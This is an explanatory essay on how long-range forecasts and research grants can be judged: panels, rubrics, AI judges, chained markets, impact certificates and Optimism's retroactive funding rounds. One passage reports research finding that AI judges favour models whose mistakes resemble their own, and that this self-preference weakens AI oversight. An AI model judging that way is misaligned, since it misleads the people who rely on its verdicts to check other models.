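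*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small trial of the idea. A researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, was checking claims about the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters predicted the probability she would assign to each claim after investigating it, and she investigated a random selection. If forecasters can do this well, readers get an approximation of her judgment on every claim, though she investigates only a few. But the forecasters were predicting one person's opinion, so someone who knew how she thought could do well without learning much about the Industrial Revolution.

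Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to train algorithms to predict what people would conclude if they took their time, using many quick judgments and a smaller number of slow ones. More than 800 people gave 25,174 judgments, some on rough numerical estimates and others on whether political statements were true. The researchers concluded that their data had serious limitations and presented the work mainly as a guide to doing it better, so the idea remained largely untested.

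The foundation could use a similar combination for its grants, with a ten-minute review of all 400 and a full review of the random 20. Comparing the two verdicts on those 20 would show how often the quick reviews were wrong, at least by the standard of the full reviews. But if a quarter of the grants had succeeded, the sample would contain only about five successes, too few to show how often the quick reviews miss a success. And if reviewers need fifteen years of results to judge a grant, reviewing fewer grants won't shorten the wait.

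### What better procedures can repair

A detailed rubric, or written guide to judging, deals with the ambiguities its writers foresee. After the argument about Zelensky's suit, a Polymarket question on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, lists other gaps that a careful writer could have closed. For example, a market on whether Zelensky would be *Time*'s Person of the Year for 2022 had no rule for a shared award, and the magazine named him together with "the spirit of Ukraine".

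A rubric can't supply missing evidence. *SoK* also describes a market on whether a US strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The governments involved gave different accounts, and no neutral observer could visit the site. Better wording could only have specified how to resolve the market without that evidence.

Wen and colleagues tested how well disputes can be predicted from the rules alone. They gave four AI models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, and the best model classified only 57% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They conclude that disputes come more from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, than from the wording of the rules. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because premature proposals cause many of the disputes and nobody could predict those by reading the rules.

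Blinding the panel helps prevent favouritism. The foundation can hide its adviser's forecast from the panel, though, as discussed earlier, the panel then lacks whatever the adviser knew. It can also remove the researchers' names from laboratory results. By 2032, however, specialists would probably recognise a promising new antibiotic even without the names, and they would know that its discoverers were hoping for more money.

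Adding members to a panel reduces random error quickly. If each member has an independent 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time with three members and 92% with eleven. But a larger panel does not correct mistakes that all its members share.

Appeals correct mistakes that a second group can recognise, such as the premature "yes" on the Ukrainian minerals deal. They are less useful when the two groups would read the question differently. In the Venezuelan market, a review replaced the first answer, but traders who thought the rule gave priority to official sources had reason to think that first answer was correct.

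None of these procedures prevents a question's meaning from changing before the panel votes. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), one experienced forecaster knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". FRI's 2026 post has two, the 90th-percentile standard and, in a footnote, surpassing the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Such differences can shift forecasts by decades. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about "tasks", and by 2116 when asked about "occupations".

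LEAP's members also disagreed about the starting point. Murphy reported that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard considered it close to AGI. By 2030 people will also be used to abilities that would have amazed them in 2025, and may call progress "moderate" that they would once have called "rapid". The foundation could measure this drift in standards by having its panel judge twenty past research programmes now, having the 2032 panel judge the same twenty from the same files, and checking whether the second panel is harsher.

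The second panel may also be harsher because it contains different people. Suppose a panel is half enthusiasts and half sceptics, and 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the sceptics would call progress rapid. "Rapid" then gets 60% of the vote. If two-thirds of the sceptics lose interest and leave, its share rises to 70% without anyone changing their mind. FRI could limit this by fixing each group's weight in advance, but only for groups it had recorded.

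FRI plans to run LEAP's monthly surveys until 2028, so it will have to reconvene the panel to settle the 2030 question. The AGI question has a deadline of 2100, when nearly all the current members will be dead, so a forecaster who expects AGI late in the century is predicting the votes of panelists who haven't been chosen yet.

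## Can a later, stronger AI settle today's questions?

An AI system could take the place of a human panel in 2041. By then it may be able to read every trial report and hospital record relevant to the antibiotics programme. Some forecasters have proposed leaving hard questions open until an AI can judge them.

### Waiting for a better judge

In a simple version, the foundation announces today that the most trusted AI evaluator in fifteen years' time will rate the adviser's recommendation on a numerical scale. Other forecasters, human or AI, predict that rating now, and the foundation uses their predictions to estimate how good the advice is.

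A more ambitious version postpones resolution until AGI exists, perhaps on condition that it arrives within thirty years. The main attraction is lower cost, because forecasting organisations spend much of their effort on writing precise criteria and paying people to apply them. A capable AI might need less precise criteria and apply them for almost nothing. It might also give better answers. A human panel could hardly judge how many lives the vaccine programme would have saved, while a very capable AI might at least produce a careful estimate, though it could not recover evidence that nobody recorded.

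Supporters also argue that forecasters' expectations matter more than the evaluation itself. Someone who believes that a competent judge will score her in 2041 has a reason to be careful in 2026, even if the judge never appears. But until 2041 she gets no feedback and builds no track record.

### Paying forecasters after AGI

The forecasters will be paid only if courts still enforce the contract and the money still buys something. Suppose the chance of that is 20%. Critics say the 80% chance of no reward weakens the incentive to do research, just as reviewing only a few grants does.

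The tax is smaller if the question fails to resolve because everyone is dead or money is worthless. If there is a 50% chance that everyone dies next week, a bet that costs $50 today and pays $70 in two weeks returns only $35 on average. But the bettor gains $20 if people survive, and would have had little use for the $50 otherwise. This argument applies to money that people would otherwise have saved, but not to time spent on research, which is the main thing careful forecasters put in. A forecaster who spends an afternoon on research gives up that afternoon whatever happens later.

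Resolving a question only in some futures also distorts the forecasts. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that an AI good enough to judge the programme will exist by 2041. The adviser gives the programme a 50% chance of success in that case, because such an AI would also speed up drug development, and 20% otherwise. Its overall forecast is

1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 20% = 30%

But the foundation will compute a score only if the judge exists, so the adviser does best to report 50%. The foundation can avoid this by asking for the two forecasts separately and having a human panel judge the question if no suitable AI appears. No such backup is possible for a question about human extinction.

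### Predicting a smarter mind

A forecaster can forecast the verdict of a judge that knows far more than they do without following its reasoning. By the reflection principle, a forecaster who trusts the judge and gives the programme a 30% chance of success should expect the judge's verdict to average 30%.

The difficulty is greater if she suspects that the judge will answer a different question because its values have changed, which is one of the exceptions to deference described earlier. An AI in 2041 might judge research by standards that nobody in 2026 would recognise or accept. The foundation can limit this risk by writing down its values now and leaving only the facts to the judge. It could state how much it would pay for each extra year of healthy life, and whether it counts a year in Lagos the same as a year in London.

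### Chained markets

The chain of markets described earlier, in which each market pays out at the next one's price, is meant to spare traders the long wait. If each market ran for a year, only the 2040 market would pay out based on the 2041 verdict, and each trader's money would be tied up for one year.

This fails if a wrong price persists. Suppose a contract is worth 70 cents but trades at 40, and everyone expects it to trade at 40 next year too. A trader who buys at 40 cents this year gets 40 cents back. To profit from being right, she has to buy again every year until 2041, and an expected gain from 40 cents to 70 over fifteen years is only 3.8% a year. An ordinary investment at 5% would earn her more, so nobody has much reason to correct the price early.

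The usual reply is that the price needn't stay wrong for long. If the price rises from 40 to 44 cents within a year, the trader earns 10%. The 2040 market should be accurate, because its traders will soon see the verdict. Traders in 2039 who expect this accuracy will bid the price up, as will those in 2038, and so on back to the present.

That reasoning needs each year's traders to trust the next year's. Suppose the 2040 market would trade at 70 cents, but traders in every earlier year think there is a 10% chance that the next market will be stuck at 40. The 2039 price is then 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 cents, and the price k years before 2040 is

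40 + 30 × 0.9ᵏ

The price in 2026, fourteen links back, is about 47 cents, so less than a quarter of the correction remains. With five-year links, the same doubts would leave the 2026 price at 64 cents, but traders would have to lock up their money for five years at a time.

### Looking up an answer

Researchers can't test a judge from 2041, but they have measured how well current AI resolves ordinary questions. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 about court cases, hurricanes, diplomacy and other news, all due to resolve by the end of the year. In January 2026, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

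An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. The system had wrongly answered yes once and no once, and had answered two questions that it should have annulled because the data was unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

For long-range questions, missed annulments are the more worrying error. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, which suggests that about 45 of the full set should have been annulled. The system annulled five, all because of Claude, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Over fifteen years many sources will disappear or change their definitions, and a judge that always finds an answer would hide these problems.

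The agents struggled most with databases that they had to search by filling in a form, and with events that had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence about the list. Newspapers would certainly report an American attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports would show that none had happened, but few newspapers report every change to a sanctions list.

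The 95% accuracy also applies to a favourable set of questions. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and the researchers kept only those that passed several checks. One check required an AI to be very certain that another AI could resolve the question. Every event was also less than four months old.

Accuracy was lower on questions people had written for a real market. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis, gave three language models 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, with up to ten web pages of evidence for each. The best way of combining their answers was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering no. The models were small or old even when the thesis appeared in May 2026, so the best current ones would probably do better.

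Some of the failures were due mostly to missing evidence, not a lack of intelligence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Another asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level by the start of 2026. The pages contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, so the models had no way to know, but they again answered no.

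Results also depend heavily on the subject. Combined accuracy in the thesis was 93% on sports and 58% on companies. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o model resolved 89.3% of a set of Polymarket questions correctly, including 99.7% of those on sports. The answers that people submit to UMA are right 98.2% of the time. Some recorded facts are laborious to extract. For example, somebody has to transcribe the video of a rally to count how often Donald Trump said "steel mill".

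### Judging a contested one

If the foundation asks whether deaths from resistant infections fell below a stated figure in 2041, an AI judge mainly has to find the right table. Whether the programme was worth its cost is a different kind of question, and these accuracy figures don't apply to it.

Even factual questions can require judgment about what to infer. One question in the Kalshi set was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The evidence put the cuts in the House of Representatives' bill at about $625 billion and indicated that the Senate's bill would cut over $200 billion more. All three models noted that the Senate's cuts would exceed the threshold, but they wrongly answered no because no page showed that a bill had become law. A person who knew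 that the deadline for evidence had passed might have searched further.

Wen and colleagues tested five AI models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA's token holders had settled. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final answer on 89.6% of the questions, and the worst on 71.4%. Consistency also varied, with Qwen Max giving the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the questions and GPT-4o on only 64%.

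The 89.6% is a rate of agreement with the voters, who may themselves have been wrong. By this measure, a model that thought Zelensky was wearing a suit would have been counted as wrong. Premature proposals, which cause many disputes, are also easy to settle once the event is over. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each decision, but no technical barrier enforced this, so a model could have come across the result.

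The same difficulty would affect any test of AI on contested questions, because researchers can check the judge's answers only against another judge's verdict.

### Errors that judge and adviser share

If the adviser overrates animal tests because the scientific literature does, a judge that learned from the same literature may approve of its reasoning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This extends earlier findings that models favour their own answers, known as self-preference. The paper also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their capabilities increase. A stronger judge in 2041 could therefore know much more than today's adviser and still share some of its errors.

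The three models in the Kalshi experiment often made the same mistakes, even though they came from different companies. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time. All three would have been wrong together on about seven questions, but this happened on 114. Meta's Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

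The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. If judges' errors all have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, averaging n of them reduces noise only as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + 0.6 × (n − 1))

By this formula, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are worth fewer than 1.7. The foundation would gain more from adding one judge with different weaknesses than from adding any number of similar ones.

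Some of the overlap arose because the experiment gave all three models the same pages. If the pages left out Glen Powell, no model could find him. The foundation could include a human panel and an outside laboratory among its judges, and ask each judge to do its own search. It should also measure how often the judges make the same mistakes on past programmes with known results, since coming from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent.

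Agreement is still useful for deciding which answers people should check. When the three models were unanimous and unusually confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. The foundation could accept the unanimous, confident answers and send the rest to experts. But the confidence threshold came from questions with known answers that were only months old, and there is no reason to expect it to work for judgments about a programme's worth.

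In a second version of the experiment, the models debated by reading each other's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to 76%. The thesis attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but its figures don't support that as the main cause. Only 88 individual answers changed during the debates, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, while the debating version produced about 80 more wrong verdicts. Most of the drop must have happened before the models saw each other's arguments, perhaps because the two versions used different prompts.

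A judge in 2041 may also have been trained on the forecasts it is judging. If the foundation publishes its adviser's report, the report and thousands of articles repeating it could become part of the judge's training data. The forecast would then influence the verdict that determines its score. The foundation could keep the report private and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that would later prove nobody had altered the report. This would hide one report, but other companies' advisers may give similar advice in public.

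### Fixing the model or the way of choosing it

People who will gain or lose from a verdict may try to influence the choice of judge. The political economist Andrew Hall proposes a safeguard in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency businesses. Whoever creates a contract would record on a blockchain the exact version of the model that will resolve it, the prompt and the permitted sources, so that traders could inspect them before they bet.

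Nobody can bribe a fixed model or change what it learned, but people can still tamper with what it reads. Hall describes a contract about territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. An honest source can also mislead if it is updated late. Another contract depended on when a US government website showed that a shutdown had ended. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. A judge that compared several sources would be harder to mislead, provided its prompt allowed it to overrule the website.

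Hall argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for how it tends to rule. That may be enough for a fair bet, but the resulting price forecasts the judge's verdict, and the foundation wants to know about the programme itself. With a fixed model, forecasters could at least practise by giving it invented news from 2041 and seeing how it ruled, but the programme's staff could do the same to find out which kinds of report get a favourable verdict.

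Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that fixing the model helps only if others can reproduce its decisions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If a model would answer yes to a borderline question 70% of the time, the majority of 21 runs would be yes about 97% of the time. This makes the outcome more predictable, but no more likely to be correct. The foundation would also have to keep a working copy of the model for fifteen years, because companies retire old models, and save the evidence it used, because web pages change.

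The larger drawback is that a model fixed in 2026 would lack the improvement that made waiting attractive. The foundation could instead fix the procedure for choosing a judge. For example, it could promise to use whichever model in 2041 is most accurate on a secret set of research programmes with known results, excluding models from the adviser's developer. Someone would still have to assemble that set and decide what to do if the procedure produced an absurd choice. Hall accepts that people would continue to decide which models to trust and when to replace them.

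The foundation could also keep the 2026 model as a check on its successor and give both the same file of evidence in 2041. Any disagreement would then have to come from the models, and the foundation could examine whether the newer one had detected something the older one missed or was applying different standards.

### Answers that anyone can check

A reader doesn't have to trust the author of a proof. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A false step will fail this check even if the checker and the author learned from the same text.

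In 2026 AI systems settled many long-open mathematical problems. In October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. Software had checked the proof, but a committee of five outside experts still reviewed it before accepting it in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. A proof checker can't settle that dispute. It also can't determine whether the formal definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind, so people have to read the theorem's statement even if they never read the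 proof.

Few long-range questions are mathematical, but some others have answers that people could check without relying on a judge's opinion:

| Question | What could settle it | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is a mathematical conjecture true? | A proof or disproof that software can check | Whether the formal statement matches the conjecture |
| Can anyone break a particular cipher? | The decrypted message | Very little |
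| Can a new compound kill a resistant strain? | Repeated laboratory tests | Which doses and conditions matter |
| Did deaths from resistant infections fall below a stated figure? | Hospital and death records | How to assign a cause of death |
| Would vaccines have saved more lives? | No direct observation | What would have happened in a world that never existed |
| Was the programme worth its cost? | No observation alone | How much each of its results matters |

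For both the cipher and the compound, a single success proves that the answer is yes, but years of failure don't prove that it is no. The foundation could resolve whether anyone will find such a compound by 2041, because failure by the deadline would count as a no, but it couldn't resolve whether such a compound exists. In mathematics, however, a proof can sometimes establish that something is impossible.

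Better AI should move some questions towards the top of the table. For example, an AI system might design an antibiotic in 2033 that independent laboratories could test within months, and the foundation would then know eight years early that the science was possible. The foundation still couldn't tell how much credit its grant deserved, because another team might have found the compound anyway.

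## Can work be paid for by what a later judge says it achieved?

Under retroactive funding, the foundation would promise to pay, in 2041, for whatever a programme turned out to have achieved. Until then, investors rather than the foundation would choose which programmes to back. This moves the forecasting from the foundation's adviser to people who lose money when they are wrong, but they still have to forecast a judge's verdict.

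### How an impact certificate works

Suppose a team of chemists wants to search for new antibiotics but has no money. The team issues an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for its work, and sells it to an investor to pay for the laboratory. In 2041, when the results are known, a foundation's judge values them and the foundation buys the certificate at that price. If the search failed, the certificate is worthless and the investor loses her money.

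Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the arrangement in *Impact Markets* to venture capital for charity. He calls the last buyers "final oracular funders", because everyone else in the chain is trying to predict what they will say.

Suppose the foundation promises $100 million if its judge declares the search a success, and nothing otherwise. An investor thinks this has a 30% chance. She wants a return of 10% a year for tying up her money in something so risky, and she thinks there is one chance in five that the foundation will have closed or changed its mind. The most she will pay today is

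$100 million × 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 1.1¹⁵ = $5.7 million

The price reflects her forecast of the verdict, but anyone who read 5.7% as the chance of success would underestimate it by a factor of five. To recover the 30%, they would need to know what return she wanted and how much she trusted the foundation.

She is also forecasting the judge's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the judge approves one failed programme in five, a certificate for a search that everyone knows will fail is still worth $3.8 million.

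Investors want compensation for the wait and for the risk that the prize is never paid. If the search costs $10 million, a $100 million prize won't attract enough money, and the foundation would have to promise $174 million. With a 30% chance of paying out and a discount rate of 5% a year, that promise costs the foundation about $25 million in today's money, compared with $10 million for an ordinary grant. The prize is a good deal only if investors can find programmes at least two and a half times as likely to succeed as the ones the foundation would have picked. If the results came after one year instead of fifteen, the programmes would need to be only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. Investors might find such programmes if they know the chemists personally, or can check their plans for less than the foundation would spend.

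### The impact purchase

Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact in 2014. Participants would treat owning the certificate for a good deed as equivalent to having done it, and would pay as much for the certificate as they would have paid to make the deed happen. Christiano accepted that valuing a certificate would be just as subjective as valuing the work behind it, but he hoped for other benefits, such as making teams say openly who deserved the credit for what.

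Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher, tried this with real money in 2015. They planned ten rounds of $1,000 each, in which they would buy shares of the credit for finished projects. They would use an auction in which sellers did best by naming the lowest price they would accept.

Eight people or teams applied to the first round, offering work including research, teaching, translation and party planning. The organisers bought shares in two projects. In one, they paid $600 for half the credit for a blog post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works. Kuhn told his readers that they should now consider the post only half as much of a good deed as before.

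To value the post, the organisers guessed that a full understanding of donation matching would be worth $6,000 a year to the charities they had in mind. They also guessed that the post provided a thirtieth of that understanding and that the benefit would last three years:

$6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600 of extra donations

They used such figures only to compare projects with each other, so an error that inflated every estimate equally would not affect the comparisons. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) says that it was hard to evaluate projects both accurately and quickly enough to justify the effort for such small sums.

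*Impact purchase round 2* reports a payment of $1,000 for a seventieth of the founding of a charity discussion group in Melbourne, which implies a price of $70,000 for the whole. In the third round, the organisers bought another seventieth for $1,700, implying $119,000, and Owen Cotton-Barratt bought 0.4% for $200, implying $50,000. The founders had done this work in 2013, yet one buyer's implied price was more than twice the other's in the same month. With so few traders, nobody bought at the lower price to sell at the higher one.

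By December 2015 the organisers had spent $5,000, half of the impact purchase's budget. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) announced that they would spend the rest in a single round and stop trying to give participants an incentive to be honest, because the auction had taken up too much of buyers' and sellers' time.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people bet now on how historians will later rate a piece of scholarship, without anyone buying the work itself. Universities could consult the odds when deciding whom to hire. Historians would judge the work long after it was done and owe the scholars no favours. But bettors would also have to predict what historians will care about and which scholars will have left good records.

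### Optimism's funding rounds

The largest trials were in cryptocurrency. Optimism is a network built on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, and depends on free software that earns its developers nothing. In July 2021 Optimism published *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, in which Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, proposed rewarding such work after the fact, on the principle that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful".

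A group of judges called the Results Oracle would give money to projects that had already proved valuable. A project could raise money beforehand by selling tokens. If the judges later awarded $100,000 to a project with a million tokens, they would offer to buy every token at 10 cents, so anyone who had paid 4 cents to help the project start would more than double their money. Buterin described the tokens as essentially "a prediction market for what the results oracle will fund".

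The funding rounds that followed paid projects directly, so they tested the judges but not the investors. In the first round, in late 2021, voters divided $1 million among 58 of 76 nominated projects, with a median award of $14,670 (Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*). Optimism had selected 24 voters, and 22 took part (Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, 2021). From the second round on, Optimism paid in its own token, OP. In the second round, 69 voters allocated 10 million OP (Optimism's *RetroPGF2*).

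The rounds soon grew too large for anyone to judge carefully. Carl Cervone's company, Open Source Observer, collects data on the projects. Cervone, in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, describes how Optimism kept changing the voters' task:

| Round | What voters judged | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (2023) | About 200 projects, with an amount for each | Every voter invented their own method |
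| 3 (2023) | More than 600 projects, with an amount for each | Voters felt overwhelmed, and borderline projects campaigned for votes |
| 4 (2024) | Measures of a project's use, instead of projects | The measures missed quality and momentum |
| 5 (2024) | 20 to 30 projects each, in groups sorted by expertise | Awards were too equal, and splitting a project paid |

In the third round, a project needed votes from at least 17 of the 145 voters to receive any funding. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) describes applicants sending mass messages to voters to reach that number. In a small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 such messages each. Voters also complained that nobody had defined "impact" clearly enough to vote on it. Awards differed little between outstanding and ordinary projects, with a project in the top 1% receiving about six times as much as the median one. The project with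 the largest award received 660,000 OP for a team of over 100 people, or roughly 6,000 OP each, while people who applied as individuals averaged about 15,000 OP.

This was partly because Optimism gave each project the median of the amounts its voters chose. Suppose 13 voters give a large project 2% of the money and 7 give it 15%. The median is 2%, so the seven larger votes have no effect. If the team had entered its work as five small projects and received 2% for each, it would have collected 10%. Cervone thinks something similar happened in the fifth round, because many voters like to give every project a little and are reluctant to make large awards.

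Taking the mean would have given the project 6.6%, but a single extreme vote could then have moved the result. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* describes this trade-off between expressive voting rules and robust ones. Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism’s Retroactive Project Funding*, propose a rule under which voters cannot gain by misreporting their opinions. That would remove one source of error, but honest voters who skim 600 applications could still misjudge them.

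There was some evidence that the choice of voters mattered. In the fifth round, experts and non-experts chose different projects and spread the money differently. Cervone recalls that about 80% of the voters who answered a survey afterwards preferred the experts' allocation. But the survey measured voters' preferences, and nobody had an independent figure for what the projects were worth.

In 2025 Optimism's voters chose between formulas that turned measures such as usage and deposits into awards, instead of judging individual projects, as Cervone explains in *Retro Funding S7*. A formula can apply the same standard to thousands of projects. But voters still have to judge which formula to use. In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone had found three distinct blocs among voters weighing measures in the fourth round, so an investor would have had to guess which bloc would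 prevail. Goodhart's law also applies, since developers can aim for the measures in the formula.

By November 2024 Optimism had awarded over 50 million OP. After five rounds, Cervone wrote that no data yet showed that retroactive funding produced better outcomes than other methods. Owocki's *Retroactive Funding* (2026) calls the method the most widely adopted new way of funding public goods and lists three other networks that have copied it. But Owocki's organisation, Gitcoin, runs funding programmes of this kind, and adoption shows mainly that organisers find the method attractive. Even Owocki regards three problems as unsolved: a bias towards established projects, the quality of the judging, and developers' need for money before they have results.

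Investors could supply that early money, but many of Optimism's voters disliked them. In the third round, some argued that projects with venture capital should receive nothing, and others demanded that applicants disclose any they had. Buterin had proposed that early backers profit from a project's success. If later judges hold a project's investors against it, the certificates lose their value to those backers, whom the scheme needs most.

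Astral Codex Ten and Manifund, a charitable funding site, tried the investing step in 2023. People could buy stakes in small forecasting projects, and a $20,000 fund was available to buy certificates afterwards from the projects that succeeded. A trial this small, with results due within months, can show whether people will trade certificates, but not how they would price a result fifteen years away.

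### Deep funding

People seem better at saying which of two projects mattered more than how much either was worth. Cervone drew this lesson from Optimism's rounds. Buterin's "deep funding", which he launched in late 2024, builds on the same idea to divide money among the many pieces of software that a system such as Ethereum relies on, directly or indirectly.

Anyone may submit a model that gives every piece of software a weight, which is its share of the credit. Human jurors compare a small sample of pairs of software. The organisers then favour the models that agree best with the jurors and use those models' weights to distribute the money, including to software that no juror looked at.

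Suppose a juror says that one library contributed four times as much as another. Model A gives them 30% and 10% of the credit, a ratio of three, and model B gives them 20% each, a ratio of one. If the organisers score each model by the squared difference between the logarithms of the ratios, the penalties are

for A: (ln 4 − ln 3)² = 0.08

for B: (ln 4 − ln 1)² = 1.92

This lets jurors influence funding for many more projects than they could review, for the same reason that reviewing a few randomly chosen grants can encourage accurate forecasts about all of them. But the models are predicting the jurors' judgments, so if jurors overrate software whose name they recognise, the best-scoring model will learn to overrate it too and will repeat that mistake across thousands of projects.

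### Gambles that investors should refuse

Retroactive funding can also pay people to do harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out that investors profit if a project does good and pay nothing extra if it does damage. (Cotton-Barratt is the same person who had bought certificates in 2015.)

Imagine a laboratory that wants to release a modified virus to fight resistant bacteria. There is an even chance that it does $10 million worth of good or $20 million worth of harm, so its expected value is

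0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $20 million = −$5 million

Nobody should fund the release. But a certificate's price can't fall below zero, because its owner can throw it away. The certificate sells for $10 million if the release goes well and for nothing if it goes badly, so at even odds it is worth $5 million on average. Leaving aside delay and doubt, investors would therefore finance the release if it cost $1 million.

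Ordinary companies have a similar asymmetry, since shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Courts and regulators restrain companies to some extent, and could restrain charitable projects too. They can do little, however, when the harm spreads across the world or nobody can trace it. The foundation could demand a deposit against damage, but the deposit would have to be $20 million for a $1 million project, and the laboratory couldn't use the money until the risk had passed.

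Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think the problem is hard to fix. They add that setting up an impact market is itself a risky project of this kind, so nobody should ever be paid retroactively for doing it.

### Paying for what people should have expected

One reply is to pay according to a project's expected value when it began. A comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* proposes a measure called "attributed impact", which can never exceed the value that market participants expected beforehand. The virus release had a negative expected value, so its certificate would be worth nothing even if all went well, and investors would avoid it.

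The details of the rule matter a great deal. Compare the virus release with two other projects. A long shot has a 30% chance of doing $10 million worth of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is $3 million. A close call has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $9 million of harm, for an expected value of $0.5 million. These are the average payments to investors under four rules:

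| The funder pays | Long shot | Virus release | Close call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the result | $3m | $5m | $5m |
| The value of the result, up to the earlier expectation | $0.9m | 0 | $0.25m |
| The value of the result, if the earlier expectation was positive | $3m | 0 | $5m |
| The earlier expectation, whatever the result | $3m | 0 | $0.5m |

A cap on the payment keeps investors away from the virus but also from the long shot, which earns them $0.9 million on average although it is worth $3 million. Paying in full for any project with a positive expected value gives the close call ten times what it was worth. The last rule pays each worthwhile project exactly what it was worth, but it pays the same for a failure as for a success, and the result matters only as evidence of what a sensible person would have expected at the start.

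To rule out harmful gambles, the judge in 2041 has to estimate what results could have been expected in 2026. Retroactive funding was meant to avoid this kind of prediction, since its appeal was that judging the past is easier than predicting the future. The judge must also decide whose expectations count, because the laboratory may have known of a danger that it never mentioned to investors.

Even if one funder follows the careful rule, investors may still back a risky project because a less careful funder might pay for it. Suppose there are ten potential funders and each has a 5% chance of paying for good results without asking about the risk. The chance that at least one will is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The virus release then earns investors $2 million on average, which still covers its cost.

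### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely to turn out that way. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the ending they had been told as more likely, given the events in the account, than did people who hadn't been told any ending.

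Hindsight bias also affects judgments of responsibility. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some people judged in advance whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters of them thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Among others who were told that the flood had happened, more than half called the decision not to take precautions negligent. Warning them about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

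A judge with this bias would let the virus release through. Suppose the release went well, and in 2041 the judge estimates that the chance of disaster had been 20%, when it was really 50%. The expected value then appears to be

0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

and the foundation pays $4 million for a gamble worth −$5 million. Any estimate of the danger below one in three would make the project look worthwhile. Investors gain from the bias when things go well and lose nothing from it when they go badly, because the certificate is worthless then anyway.

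The foundation could hide the result from its judge and supply only documents from 2026, though a disaster or a famous new antibiotic would be hard to hide. It could instead give the documents to an AI model trained before the work began, or ask independent forecasters to record the work's expected value at the start. The market's early price would be a poor substitute for that record because certificate owners could bid it up.

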